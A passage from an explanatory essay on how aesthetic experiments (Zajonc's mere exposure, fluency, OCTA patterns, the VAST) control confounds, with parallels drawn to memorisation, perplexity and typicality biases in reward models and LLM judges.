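Even so, the crossing showed that the number of lines changed which other property better predicted how pleasing people found a pattern, an effect that a simpler design would have missed. Curvature was the better predictor when there were few lines, and entropy was better when there were many and they merged into a texture.

Researchers may also have used "complexity" to mean three different things, with different effects on beauty. Marin and Leder cite an analysis by Marcos Nadal and colleagues that sorts earlier studies by what the experimenters changed. When they added elements, beauty tended to rise steadily with complexity. When they changed how the elements were organised, beauty fell or followed a U-shaped curve, and when they changed symmetry, it followed an inverted U.

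### Varying order and complexity separately

OCTA, a free program by Van Geert and colleagues, generates patterns for such experiments. Van Geert and colleagues define order as the structure and organisation of the information in a stimulus, and complexity as the quantity and variety of that information, so a pattern can be both complex and orderly. The user chooses where the elements go, for instance on a grid, and then chooses values for their shape, size, colour and orientation. For each of these features, the user also picks a rule for arranging the values, such as repetition, mirror symmetry or a gradual change. Finally, the user adds exceptions.

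In a grid of 18 red circles and 18 blue squares in alternating columns, replacing the two kinds of element with four in a regular sequence raises complexity and preserves order. Swapping the positions of a few circles and squares lowers order but leaves complexity unchanged, because the grid still contains 18 of each. Swapping only their colours changes both properties, because it adds blue circles and red squares, making four kinds of element. Turning one circle green also changes both.

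Order and complexity cannot be fully separated. If all 36 elements are identical red circles, rearranging them on the grid cannot make it less orderly, so a full factorial design has no stimulus that combines minimum variety with disorder. *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation* (Van Geert and Wagemans, 2018) treats the two properties as partly opposed for this kind of reason, but also as complementary, because order makes a very complex pattern easier to take in. Van Geert and colleagues add that perceived order and complexity may be harder to separate than the program's counts of them.

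The distinction between order and complexity also applies to text. A tester can lower the order of an answer without changing its words by shuffling the paragraphs. Adding a fifth point to a well-organised list of four raises complexity and mostly keeps the order. Rewriting the answer "in more detail" usually changes both, so the score alone will not show which change the judge responded to.

### Measured and perceived complexity

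A program can count the elements in a pattern it has generated. For other images, researchers often measure complexity by the size of the compressed file, because a repetitive image takes fewer bytes than a varied one. File size correlated at 0.95 with rated complexity for Güçlütürk and colleagues' patterns, but it works less consistently elsewhere. Marin and Leder found that file size and contrast tracked people's ratings best for photographs of scenes, whereas for paintings only an edge-detection measure did as well.

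*Complexity in Complexity* (2025) reports that counting the segments and objects in natural images is not enough to predict how complex people find them. One participant said that an image seemed more complex the more unusual its mix of elements was. The researchers therefore had Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, score how surprising each image was. Combined with object counts and pixel measurements, these scores predicted people's ratings on one dataset better than Gemini's own complexity ratings did. But surprise depends on what a viewer has seen before, which makes it a form of novelty. Two photographs matched on perceived complexity may therefore differ in how much of that complexity comes from detail and how much from novelty. Software like that described in *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* avoids this problem by computing properties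 from the image alone, but pictures matched this way may not look equally complex to people.

A manipulation check can show that viewers noticed the intended change. In *Influence of Complexity and Gestalt Principles on Aesthetic Preferences for Building Façades*, architects designed drawings at three levels of complexity, and viewers' complexity ratings correlated with the intended levels at 0.95 for one set of façades and 0.92 for the other. The simplest façades got higher aesthetic ratings. Complexity changed as planned, but a façade with more windows and mouldings may also look older or more expensive, and researchers can't rule that out without asking viewers.

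Marin and Leder object that most research on complexity used artificial stimuli with no emotional content, although Berlyne's theory was about how people explore the world. Their four experiments presented scenes, paintings and Romantic music to 152 people for 25 seconds at a time, about as long as museum visitors spend on a painting. Whether people found complex items more or less pleasant depended on the type of stimulus and on whether the viewers were men or women. Van Geert and colleagues see a risk in relying on realistic pictures instead, and want findings from them repeated with controlled patterns. OCTA lets users put photographs of flowers or butterflies into the grid, though the result is still very different from a painting.

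The drawbacks of controlled stimuli can be greater when testing a preference model than when testing a person. The training data for a model built on votes about photographs and illustrations may contain no random polygons, and the model's score for one may be a poor guide to how it scores the pictures it was built for. If adding detail raises the scores of generated patterns, the tester still has to add detail to ordinary pictures and see whether their scores rise too.

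## Novelty and familiarity: the mere exposure experiments

Novelty depends on what a viewer has seen before, so an experimenter can make a picture more familiar by showing it again, without altering it. This avoids a problem in the studies of rectangles and patterns, where changing one property always changed another. The experimenter still has to choose which items to show often and which to show rarely, and a careless choice reintroduces the confounds.

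The social psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that repeated exposure alone is enough to make people like something more. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) called exposure "mere" when it only let a person perceive the item. His first evidence came from counts of words in print. In 126 of 154 pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad", the word with the meaning people preferred was also the more common one. But this correlation does not show that frequency causes liking. As Zajonc pointed out, people may like roses because so many grow, or they may grow many because they already like them.

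### Rotating the words

In an earlier experiment, Johnson, Thomson and Frincke varied exposure directly by asking people to pronounce nonsense words up to ten times. Words repeated often gained in rated "goodness". But each word was repeated the same number of times for every participant, with "jandara" always appearing ten times and "mecburi" once, so something about "jandara" itself could have produced the gain.

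Zajonc fixed this with a rotation. He took 12 seven-letter words, which he passed off as Turkish, and six frequencies of exposure, with two words at each frequency. His 72 participants formed six groups of 12, and the words changed places from group to group. If the letters A to F stand for the six pairs of words, one such rotation looks like this:

| Group | Never shown | Shown once | Twice | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times |
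|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| 2 | B | C | D | E | F | A |
| 3 | C | D | E | F | A | B |
| 4 | D | E | F | A | B | C |
| 5 | E | F | A | B | C | D |
| 6 | F | A | B | C | D | E |

Suppose exposure has no effect, but people rate the words in pair A 1.2 points above the others because they sound more pleasant. If everyone followed the second row, the words shown 25 times would come out 1.2 points ahead, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the difference to repetition. With the full rotation, pair A appears once in every column and raises each column's average by 0.2 points, so any difference between columns must come from something other than the words' own appeal.

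Each participant saw 86 cards in random order, for about two seconds each, and repeated each word after the experimenter. Zajonc then explained that the words were adjectives and asked participants to guess, from 0 to 6, how good a thing each one meant. All 12 words got higher average ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them no more than twice. If repetition made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 4,096. Some words also got better ratings than others however often people had seen them, but the rotation keeps that effect out of the comparison.

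Practice might have raised the words' ratings only by making the words easier to say. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with invented Chinese-like characters, which people only looked at, and 11 of the 12 characters showed the effect. He also used yearbook photographs of men, asking viewers how much they might like each man, and 9 of the 12 photographs showed the effect. Ease of processing, which is broader than ease of pronunciation, remains a leading explanation.

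### How large the effect is, and when it stops

In Zajonc's data, ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 5 to 10 exposures raised ratings about as much as going from 1 to 2. This explains why Amster and Glasman found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. If someone has already seen a word a thousand times, ten more exposures increase the total by only 1%.

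Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of more than 200 experiments found a reliable but modest effect, with an average correlation of about 0.26, so exposure accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in liking. Zajonc saw no decline in liking even at 25 exposures, but a 2017 meta-analysis by Matthew Montoya and colleagues, which pooled 268 curves from 81 articles, found that liking rises with exposure and eventually falls. As with complexity, an inverted U in pooled data may not describe each person or each kind of item.

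Zajonc also had to address Berlyne's evidence that people and animals turn towards new things. He argued that this differs from liking them, and cited a study by Harrison in which one group rated items for liking and another explored them. The more one group explored an item, the less the other group tended to like it, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69. Using looking time to measure preference would therefore have made the less-liked items appear to be the preferred ones.

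### Familiar and unfamiliar Impressionists

Two studies have used paintings, which have more quality to detect than nonsense words, to test whether people can mistake familiarity for quality. Cutting (2003), in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure*, began with 66 pictures from the painter Gustave Caillebotte's collection. He paired each with another picture by the same artist, similar in date, style and subject. To estimate how often people had come across the pictures, he and an assistant counted reproductions in Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 in 980 books.

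The 166 students preferred the more often reproduced picture in a pair 59% of the time. They claimed to recognise fewer than 3% of the pictures, and students who had taken art history showed the same preference as those who had not. Two other groups of adults, who saw 25 of the pairs, preferred the more often reproduced picture 57% and 58% of the time. One of these groups also judged which picture in each pair was more complex, and Cutting found no reliable link between complexity and preference.

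An obvious objection is that publishers may reproduce the better pictures more often. Cutting's colleagues suggested that viewers were simply picking the better painting, and he wrote, "I don't believe this for a moment." One of his reasons was that more than 60 children aged six to nine, who had seen little Impressionist art, chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the children appeared to prefer bright colours and may have missed a difference in quality that adults learn to see.

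Cutting's last experiment was better because it changed exposure instead of just measuring it. During 21 lectures on perception, he showed slides of 51 of the pairs for about two seconds each, without comment. Students had the chance to see the less often reproduced picture in each pair four times and the other once. Afterwards, 116 of them chose between the two. They chose the more often reproduced picture only 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the first experiment. The percentage fell for 41 of the 51 pairs.

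Everyone in the lecture hall saw the same slides, so there was no rotation. The comparison group had taken the course two years earlier, and a difference between the two classes could explain part of the drop. Still, the three earlier adult groups had given such similar results that a nine-point drop by chance seems unlikely.

The fall does not show whether viewers initially preferred the more reproduced pictures for their quality or their familiarity. Cutting was right that if viewers were judging quality alone, a few slides should not have changed their choices. But quality could still explain the initial preference. Suppose the more reproduced picture starts seven points above an even split and the slides lower its share by nine points. It ends at 48% whether it started ahead because it is better or because people had seen it before. Cutting preferred the second explanation because it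 needs only one process, which is an argument from simplicity. The experiment was also unlikely to detect an effect of quality, since both pictures in every pair were by the same respected painter.

### Repeating bad paintings

In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Phelan and two other philosophers widened the range of quality by testing both bad and good paintings. They reasoned that if exposure increases liking regardless of a painting's value, people should come to like bad paintings too. For bad art they chose paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American who called himself the "Painter of Light" and whose work critics had called kitsch. For good art they chose little-known paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais that roughly matched the Kinkades in subject and colour.

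According to the press release *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw the paintings at different frequencies over seven weeks of classes, then rated all 60 on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. For the Millais paintings, the Tennessee release reports no significant change, but University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* quotes one of the researchers as saying that students liked them more after exposure. The decline in liking for the Kinkades is therefore the firmer finding, and it counts against the idea that repetition improves liking for any picture.

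Meskin and colleagues suggest that repeated viewing let the students notice what was wrong with the Kinkades. But the experiment used many paintings by only one good painter and one bad one, so anything that sets Kinkade apart from Millais, such as garish colour, sentimentality or a modern look, varies together with quality. Adding more students or more Kinkades would not solve this. An experimenter would need a dozen or so good painters and as many bad ones to separate bad painting from Kinkade's style, and would need to rotate their pictures through the exposure frequencies, as Zajonc did with his words.

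Big Think also reports that 48 of the 60 paintings were Kinkades, so students saw far more of his style than of Millais's. If they tired of his style, they should have rated all the Kinkades lower, including the rarely shown ones, so this alone can't explain why the often-shown ones did worse. But it could have made repetition start to lower the ratings sooner. Repetition might also deepen an initial dislike, but Big Think notes that students liked the Kinkades slightly more to begin with. Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* objects that more participants had heard of Millais than of Kinkade.

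A later blog post by the researchers, *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (2013), reveals a deeper problem with the quality criterion. It describes how they planned online follow-ups and considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as a source of bad art. After a while they came to like his paintings more, so they dropped him, reasoning that bad paintings should have become less likeable. Selecting stimuli this way makes the hypothesis impossible to refute, because a bad painting that people like more after exposure no longer counts as bad. The original choice of Kinkade doesn't have this fault, since it rested on the researchers' own judgement and the critics'.

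### Training a reward model with and without an item

Scoring the same answer 25 times does not change a finished reward model. Its exposure took place in training, so testing for familiarity means training the model again, with some items left out. Researchers call the resulting measure *counterfactual memorisation*. For a reward model, it compares the Bradley–Terry probability *p* that the model gives to a person's actual choice in two conditions:

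$$\text{memorisation} = \bar{p}_{\text{in}} - \bar{p}_{\text{out}}$$

The first term is the average over models that had the pair of answers in their training data, and the second is the average over models that did not. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.60, the pair's memorisation score is 0.35. The score is zero both when every model gets the pair right and when every model is guessing, so the two averages need to be reported separately.

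*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) used this kind of measure on ordinary text to separate general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France, from rare and specific information. Removing one document hardly affects the general knowledge, because many others contain it. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these experiments required 400 trained models, and that the most memorised texts were generally unconventional, such as tables or passages in capitals.

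Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied the measure to reward models. For each of two datasets of human choices, they trained 25 small models on different subsets, so that each pair of answers was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. Every pair therefore appeared in both conditions, like the words in Zajonc's rotation, and its own difficulty could not be mistaken for an effect of exposure. They then described the answers by 84 features, including length, politeness and refusal, added the datasets' records about users and chatbots, and looked for what predicted memorisation.

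The results for length were much as the invented dataset of 100 pairs would suggest. On new pairs, the models did well when people had chosen the longer or more complex answer and badly when people had chosen the shorter one. The models had to memorise the exceptions, some of which were one-word answers. A word counter that memorised the 20 exceptions in the invented dataset would agree with people on all 100 training pairs but would still choose the longer answer in every new pair.

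Two other shortcuts came from how researchers had built the datasets. In PRISM, which has about 58,000 pairs, the opening answers came from 21 different chatbots, and the chatbot's identity was the strongest predictor of memorisation. The reward models were not given the chatbots' names, so they evidently learned each one's style, favoured the chatbots that users favoured on average, and memorised cases where a usually popular chatbot lost. This shortcut works within PRISM, where the same 21 chatbots recur, but it could mislead when a new chatbot writes in a popular style while getting its facts wrong.

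In the other dataset, Community Alignment, all the answers came from one chatbot, so that shortcut was unavailable. Here the models did much worse on unseen choices by users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the rest in English proficiency or choice of topics, but nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment. They concluded that the models were memorising a trace of how the dataset was collected. That is plausible, but education and recruitment wave overlap so heavily that either could be responsible. Comparing the less educated users from the second wave with the few from the first would help to separate the two explanations.

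The researchers describe all these results as associations, and five held-out models per pair give only a rough estimate. They also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out choices was best after one, so their models probably memorised more than a developer's would. A partial repeat on PRISM with a model three times the size gave very similar results. To show that a chatbot's style raises an answer's score, someone would still have to change the style while keeping the content the same.

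Reward model training differs from Zajonc's "mere" exposure because the model learns which answer won, while his participants got no hint about which words were good. A closer parallel would be to add a text to a model's training data with no judgement attached and test whether the model then scores that text higher. LLM judges were probably trained on many famous literary texts in this way, and their high ratings for such texts may partly reflect recognition.

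## Fluency: making the same content easier to process

Repetition makes a word or picture easier to process. Psychologists call this ease fluency, and it may be why Zajonc's participants came to like what they had seen often. If so, making an item easier to process in other ways should also make people like it more, even the first time they see it. Some of these ways leave the item itself unchanged, so its quality cannot explain a change in how people judge it.

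### Ease as a source of pleasure

Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, turned this idea into a general theory of beauty. Some items are easier to process than others because of their own features, such as symmetry and strong contrast, or because of what the viewer has seen before. This ease feels mildly pleasant, and people usually don't know where the feeling came from, so they treat it as a reaction to the item and judge it more beautiful. The effect should be strongest when the ease is unexpected, and should disappear when people attribute the feeling to something irrelevant.

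The theory covers both perceptual fluency, the ease of identifying what something is, and conceptual fluency, the ease of grasping what it means. Reber and colleagues use "beauty" to mean immediate pleasure, which they separate from artistic value, so a painting can be beautiful in their sense and have no artistic merit.

Three earlier experiments supply much of the evidence. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments*, varied how easy pictures were to process by means other than repetition. In one experiment, people saw slightly degraded drawings of everyday objects, such as a desk or a bird. Just before each drawing, a faint outline of the same object or a different one appeared, too briefly for anyone to notice. People found the drawings prettier when the outline matched. As a manipulation check, other people pressed a key as soon as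 they recognised the object, and they were faster after a matching outline. The effect on prettiness was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation according to Albrecht and Carbon (2014), in *The Fluency Amplification Model*.

Another experiment showed circles for one second and varied their contrast with the background. People judged high-contrast circles prettier. In the remaining experiment, people liked black-and-white patterns more when they were shown them for longer. The three experiments had 109 participants in total.

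The contrast experiment has a weakness that the other two avoid: changing the contrast changes the picture, so people might simply like strong contrast. To address this, Reber and Schwarz's *The hot fringes of consciousness* (2001) crossed contrast with viewing times of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 seconds. Contrast should affect ratings at every duration if people like contrast itself, but only at short durations if they like ease, because after ten seconds even a faint circle is easy to see. Contrast raised prettiness ratings at short durations but not at ten seconds. With only 48 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect at ten seconds. Albrecht and Carbon also point out that "how pretty is this circle?" is an odd question, so people in the original contrast experiment may have guessed they were supposed to respond to contrast.

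Reber and colleagues describe a further experiment, by Winkielman and Fazendeiro, on how ease of processing affects liking. People liked a picture more after reading a related word than after an unrelated one. The experimenters then played background music, telling some participants that it might affect how easily things came to mind and others that it might affect their feelings. The preference remained in the first group but disappeared in the second. People therefore seem to base their judgement on the pleasant feeling that ease produces, and to ignore that feeling when they have another explanation for it.

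### Does fluency only make judgements stronger?

Ease of processing may only produce a vague excitement that strengthens whatever answer people are about to give, rather than being pleasant in itself. In 1987 Mandler and colleagues reported that exposure made people judge shapes as more pleasant, but also as lighter when asked about lightness and darker when asked about darkness. Later researchers could not reproduce this.

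In the 1998 experiments, some people rated how pretty the circles were and others rated how ugly they were. Suppose a faint circle scores 4 out of 7 on both questions. If ease strengthens any answer, a clearer circle might score 5 on both. If ease feels good, it should score higher for prettiness and lower for ugliness. The ratings followed the second pattern, and so did ratings of liking and disliking in the experiment on viewing time.

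Albrecht and Carbon propose another kind of amplification, which this test cannot exclude. In their view, ease strengthens the viewer's existing reaction to the item. If people already find circles mildly pleasant, a clearer circle will seem prettier and less ugly, just as if ease itself were pleasant. The view that ease feels good and the view that it strengthens an existing reaction make different predictions only for neutral and unpleasant pictures:

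| What ease does | Prettiness of a mildly pleasant shape | Ugliness of the same shape | Liking for a neutral picture | Liking for an unpleasant picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens any answer | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Feels good | Rises | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Strengthens the existing reaction | Rises | Falls | No change | Falls |

Albrecht and Carbon therefore used 60 photographs, ranging from very repulsive to very attractive, and showed a matching or non-matching outline for 7 milliseconds before each one. Thirty-five people rated the photographs on a six-point scale. Matching outlines raised the average rating of the most attractive photographs from 4.99 to 5.08 and lowered that of the most repulsive from 1.68 to 1.60. Matching outlines made no reliable difference to ratings of neutral photographs, as Albrecht and Carbon's view also predicts.

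These differences are tiny, and a second experiment with 100-millisecond outlines did not reproduce the drop for repulsive pictures. Albrecht and Carbon suggest that people discounted the ease of processing because most of them had noticed the outlines. But the manipulation check had also used 100-millisecond outlines, so it did not show that the 7-millisecond ones made pictures easier to recognise. The check's result was also weak, since its t value of 1.74 corresponds to a two-tailed p-value of about 0.09, not the 0.044 that the paper reports.

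Reber and colleagues offer a different explanation for why exposure sometimes makes people dislike something more. Each repetition makes a blurred picture of a rotting carcass easier to see. That ease is pleasant, but it also lets people recognize the unpleasant subject more clearly. Meskin and colleagues explained the falling ratings of Kinkade's paintings similarly.

### Why people also like difficult things

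A single note is easier to process than a chord, but people usually prefer the chord. Graf and Landwehr (2017) note in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* that a body of research links liking to features that make things harder to process. Ease of processing alone doesn't explain why people enjoy difficult music or unfamiliar art.

Reber and colleagues reply that expectations matter. Someone looking at a very simple pattern can see why it is easy to process, so the ease doesn't make them like it more. A moderately complex pattern that turns out to be easy is a pleasant surprise, while a very complex one isn't easy. This would produce Berlyne's inverted U. They add that complexity can make something harder to see but easier to understand, for instance when extra detail reveals what a picture is about. Experts may prefer complex art partly because training has made it easier for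 them to process and partly because they are judging its artistic value instead of their own pleasure.

Each reply is plausible, but together they could explain almost any result. Whether people prefer the simple item or the complex one, researchers can say the preferred item was easier to process, if only in some less obvious way. The theory stays testable only if they measure ease separately from preference, for example by recognition speed. Reber and colleagues agree that simplicity can't replace such a measurement. Asking about pleasure and interest separately, as Berlyne did, also helps.

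### Rhymes and long words

The fluency of a sentence may affect whether people believe it. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, collected 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings and wrote two versions of each without the rhyme. "Woes unite foes", for example, became "Misfortunes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies". In a pilot test, 20 students saw no difference in meaning between the versions. Another 60 students rated one version of each saying from 1 to 9, using three lists that rotated the versions so that each saying appeared in every form.

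| Average rating | Original rhyme | First rhyming word replaced | Second rhyming word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate description of human behaviour | 6.38 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Easy to understand | 7.06 | 6.83 | 7.11 |

The students rated the rhyming versions as more accurate by at least a point, although all 60 said that rhyming sayings were not more accurate than others, so they were unaware that rhyme had influenced their ratings. In a second paper, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh told some readers to distinguish a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning, and the advantage of rhyme shrank. The MT-Bench prompt includes a similar warning to LLM judges about length, and a tester can measure the warning's effect by running the same comparisons without it.

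In the 2000 paper, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh attributed the rhyme effect to fluency, but the evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the 1999 experiment, readers found all the versions equally easy to understand. In *Rhyme as reason*, Blohm, Dera and Willems (2023) tracked the eye movements of 54 people reading Dutch couplets. Readers found rhyming couplets more meaningful than versions without the rhyme, but did not generally read them faster. However, differences in reading time on the rhyming words partly explained why the rhyming couplets seemed more meaningful. PsyPost describes a similar finding for mirrored phrases such as "all for one, one for all". People responded to them faster than to paraphrases, and the faster responses partly explained why the phrases seemed more accurate.

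Replacing a word to remove a rhyme can also make the wording awkward, as when one of the 1999 replacements turned "Great spenders are bad lenders" into "Great spenders are bad loaners". Making similar replacements in sayings that never rhymed would show how much of the loss comes from awkward wording rather than the missing rhyme.

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, dealt with this problem by editing in both directions. Most of the undergraduates he surveyed admitted to using complicated words to seem intelligent, but in his experiments readers judged writers of more complex texts to be less intelligent. If he had only replaced short words with long ones, the awkwardness of the replacements could have explained this result. But he also simplified a sociology dissertation abstract by replacing every word of nine or more letters with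 the second-shortest alternative in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, as Business Insider's *Science says using big words to sound sophisticated makes you seem less* describes. Mechanical replacement should have made this text clumsier too, yet the simpler version still did better. In another experiment he changed only the font, and readers thought less of the author when the font was hard to read.

Preference models need not share this dislike of needless complexity, and some reward models favour jargon.

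### Perplexity and predictable text

The nearest equivalent of fluency in a language model is *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable the model finds a text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). For a text of N words whose actual probabilities were *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

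Suppose a model is given "She spread butter on" and assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three words, "the warm toast". Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. If the last word is instead "laptop", with a probability of 1/1,000, the product is 1/8,000 and the perplexity rises to 20. Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, just as fluency depends on the viewer.

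In 2024 Wataoka and colleagues examined why LLM judges tend to favour their own answers. The judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. A judge may therefore favour its own writing because that writing is predictable to it, without recognising it as its own. The study used judges that are now old, so the size of the effect may differ in current models. The result is also a correlation, and the judges could have been responding to other features that predictable answers may have had, such as fewer grammatical errors or a more conventional layout.

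Human raters may have a similar bias. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to prefer the answer that was more probable under a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and cite fluency and mere exposure among its likely causes. They argue that training on such preferences contributes to mode collapse, in which a chatbot keeps giving the same few typical answers.

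A simplified formula shows how the bias could enter a reward model:

$$r = \text{quality} - \alpha \ln(\text{perplexity})$$

Here α is the weight that raters give to typicality. If α is 0.5 and two equally good answers have perplexities of 4 and 20, the more predictable answer scores 0.8 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, about 69% of raters would choose it. A reward model that fits these choices correctly will learn to reward predictability.

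Even when two answers are matched on correctness, the more typical one may be clearer or better organised, and both are good reasons to prefer it. To separate these qualities from typicality, a researcher could reword an answer to make it less predictable and ask readers whether it is still as clear.

### Faces that are easy to compress

López and Triesch (2026), in *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, looked for a similar relationship in pictures of faces. They used variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an image into a short code (here usually 128 numbers) and rebuild the image from it. For each face, such a network has two costs:

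$$-\text{ELBO} = \text{distortion} + \text{rate}$$

Distortion measures how much the rebuilt face differs from the original. Rate measures how far the face's code departs from the network's prior distribution over codes. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is high when both are low. It is a lower bound on the log probability the network assigns to the image, so a high ELBO roughly corresponds to low perplexity in text.

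López and Triesch trained 12 networks on four collections of face photographs, without any information about attractiveness, then tested the networks on 597 new faces that people had rated. Faces with a higher ELBO tended to be rated more attractive, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.32 across the networks. The correlation was positive for every network within each of eight groups defined by ethnicity and gender.

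The correlations consistently support a link between attractiveness and ease of representation, but it is weak. The ELBO accounts for only 6% to 10% of the variation in attractiveness. When López and Triesch used some of the human ratings to find a direction in the networks' codes that correlated with attractiveness, that direction predicted the ratings of other faces much better, with a correlation of about 0.53. The codes therefore contain information about attractiveness that the ELBO doesn't capture.

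López and Triesch also did not alter any faces, and they describe their results as correlational. Smooth skin, for example, might make a face both easier to rebuild and more attractive, even if ease has no effect on attractiveness. An experimenter could test this by adding freckles or fine lines to a face, or by keeping the face the same and training a network on more faces like it. The second approach resembles the 1998 experiment with outlines, since only the ease of processing would change.

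### Low perplexity is not a feeling of ease

Fluency and perplexity both depend on the judge's past experience, and both can differ between two texts that say the same thing. But in the theory of Reber and colleagues, easy processing gives people a pleasant feeling, which makes their judgement more favourable. Language models have no known counterpart to that step. Perplexity is calculated from probabilities, and low perplexity doesn't mean less processing, because a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for a predictable word as for a surprising one.

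Human fluency and model perplexity can also diverge in practice. A hard-to-read font slows a human reader but makes no difference to a model that receives the text as tokens. Computer code may be highly predictable to a model and baffling to most people. A reward model that favours predictable text may have learned to do so from human choices, and its scores would then reflect the raters' fluency more than its own perplexity.

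An experimenter could test the role of perplexity in an LLM judge by adapting the experiment with outlines. The judge would score the same answer twice, once after a passage on the same subject and once after an unrelated passage of equal length. As a manipulation check, the experimenter would measure whether the related passage lowered the answer's perplexity. Neither passage should contain facts that help the judge decide whether the answer is correct, because those facts rather than perplexity might then affect the score. Testing both right and wrong answers would show whether lower perplexity raises the scores of both.

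## Telling good art from lookalikes: altered originals and matched paintings

In the fluency experiments, researchers tried to keep an item's quality the same and checked whether people's judgement of it changed. In tests of artistic taste, the tester instead makes a picture slightly worse and checks whether people notice.

The American psychologist Norman Meier built the Art Judgment Test in the 1920s, when schools wanted ways to spot artistic talent. Each item pairs an established artwork with a copy that has a spoiled composition, and a person's score is the number of originals they pick. Moving one tree in a landscape, for example, can unbalance the picture without changing its subject, style or colours. But people may also pick the original because they have seen it before or because the copy shows signs of the alteration.

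The Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test, or VAST, avoids the problem of fame because the German artist Karl Otto Götz drew both designs in every pair. He developed the test with Hans Eysenck, and its last version, from 1981, has 50 pairs. Test-takers try to pick the better designed picture in each pair, whether or not they like it, and guessing gets about 25 right. The answer key is the unanimous choice of eight painters and graphic artists. These artists evidently shared some standard, because eight people choosing at random would all agree on only one pair in 128, and Götz would have needed about 6,400 pairs to find 50 by luck.

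Eysenck believed that VAST scores measured good taste, a single inborn ability unrelated to intelligence or personality. *A new conception of visual aesthetic sensitivity* (Corradi, Chuquichambi and colleagues, 2020) reports that later research found the scores to be related to both intelligence and personality traits such as openness to experience. The test also has low internal consistency, meaning that people who get one pair right are not much more likely to get the others right. In 2017 Myszkowski and Storme cut it to 25 pairs that were more consistent with one another. These pairs are more likely to measure one thing, but it could be a convention, such as a taste for symmetry.

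### Agreement with a key or response to a feature

Corradi and colleagues think no revision can fix the VAST. They argue that a score for detecting beauty makes sense only if beauty belongs to objects and experts or averaged opinions can reveal it. They reject both assumptions, because they think beauty belongs to a person's experience of an object and expert opinion is not a fixed standard. Critics once admired many works that are now forgotten and rejected some that museums now prize. If Corradi and colleagues are right, the test measures only agreement with one idea of harmony.

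They propose to define aesthetic sensitivity as how strongly a feature influences a person's liking. Suppose three people take a 50-pair test whose key always favours the more balanced design. One likes balance and scores 45, one likes imbalance and scores 5, and one doesn't care and scores 25. Scoring by the key ranks the indifferent person above the one who likes imbalance, even though the latter sees the difference as clearly as the top scorer. Under the new definition, the people scoring 45 and 5 are equally sensitive to balance, in opposite directions, and the person scoring 25 is insensitive.

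Corradi and colleagues had 116 students rate black-and-white patterns from 1 to 7, then used a statistical model to estimate a slope for each student and feature. For symmetry, the slope is the gap between the student's ratings of symmetrical and asymmetrical patterns. For complexity and balance, it is the gap between ratings of patterns at the two ends of each feature's range.

| Feature | Average slope | Lowest | Highest |
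|---|---|---|---|
| Curved instead of angular outline | 1.11 | −1.41 | 4.48 |
| Symmetry | 1.88 | −1.36 | 4.07 |
| Complexity | 2.13 | −1.66 | 6.62 |
| Balance | 0.69 | −3.43 | 5.11 |

More than a quarter of the students preferred unbalanced patterns, and a test that treated balance as the right answer would mark all of them down. Students more interested in art responded slightly less to symmetry, so a test that favoured symmetry could even give them lower scores.

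Myszkowski and colleagues defend the older concept as useful for explaining other findings about art. It can also be defended without assuming that beauty is objective. A wine examination can measure how well candidates have learned the trade's standards, even if those standards will change. Similarly, Corradi and colleagues accept that social norms of beauty exist, and people taking the VAST judge which picture is better designed, which trained artists evidently can agree on. A high score then means agreement with eight painters about composition. That might be useful to an art school, but it is much less than Eysenck meant by good taste.

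Slopes show what a preference model rewards, but a steep slope for complexity may mean only that the model rewards clutter. Researchers who test AI judges on spoiled poems and degraded prose therefore still need, as Götz did, an answer key marking which version is better.

### Abstract painters against children and animals

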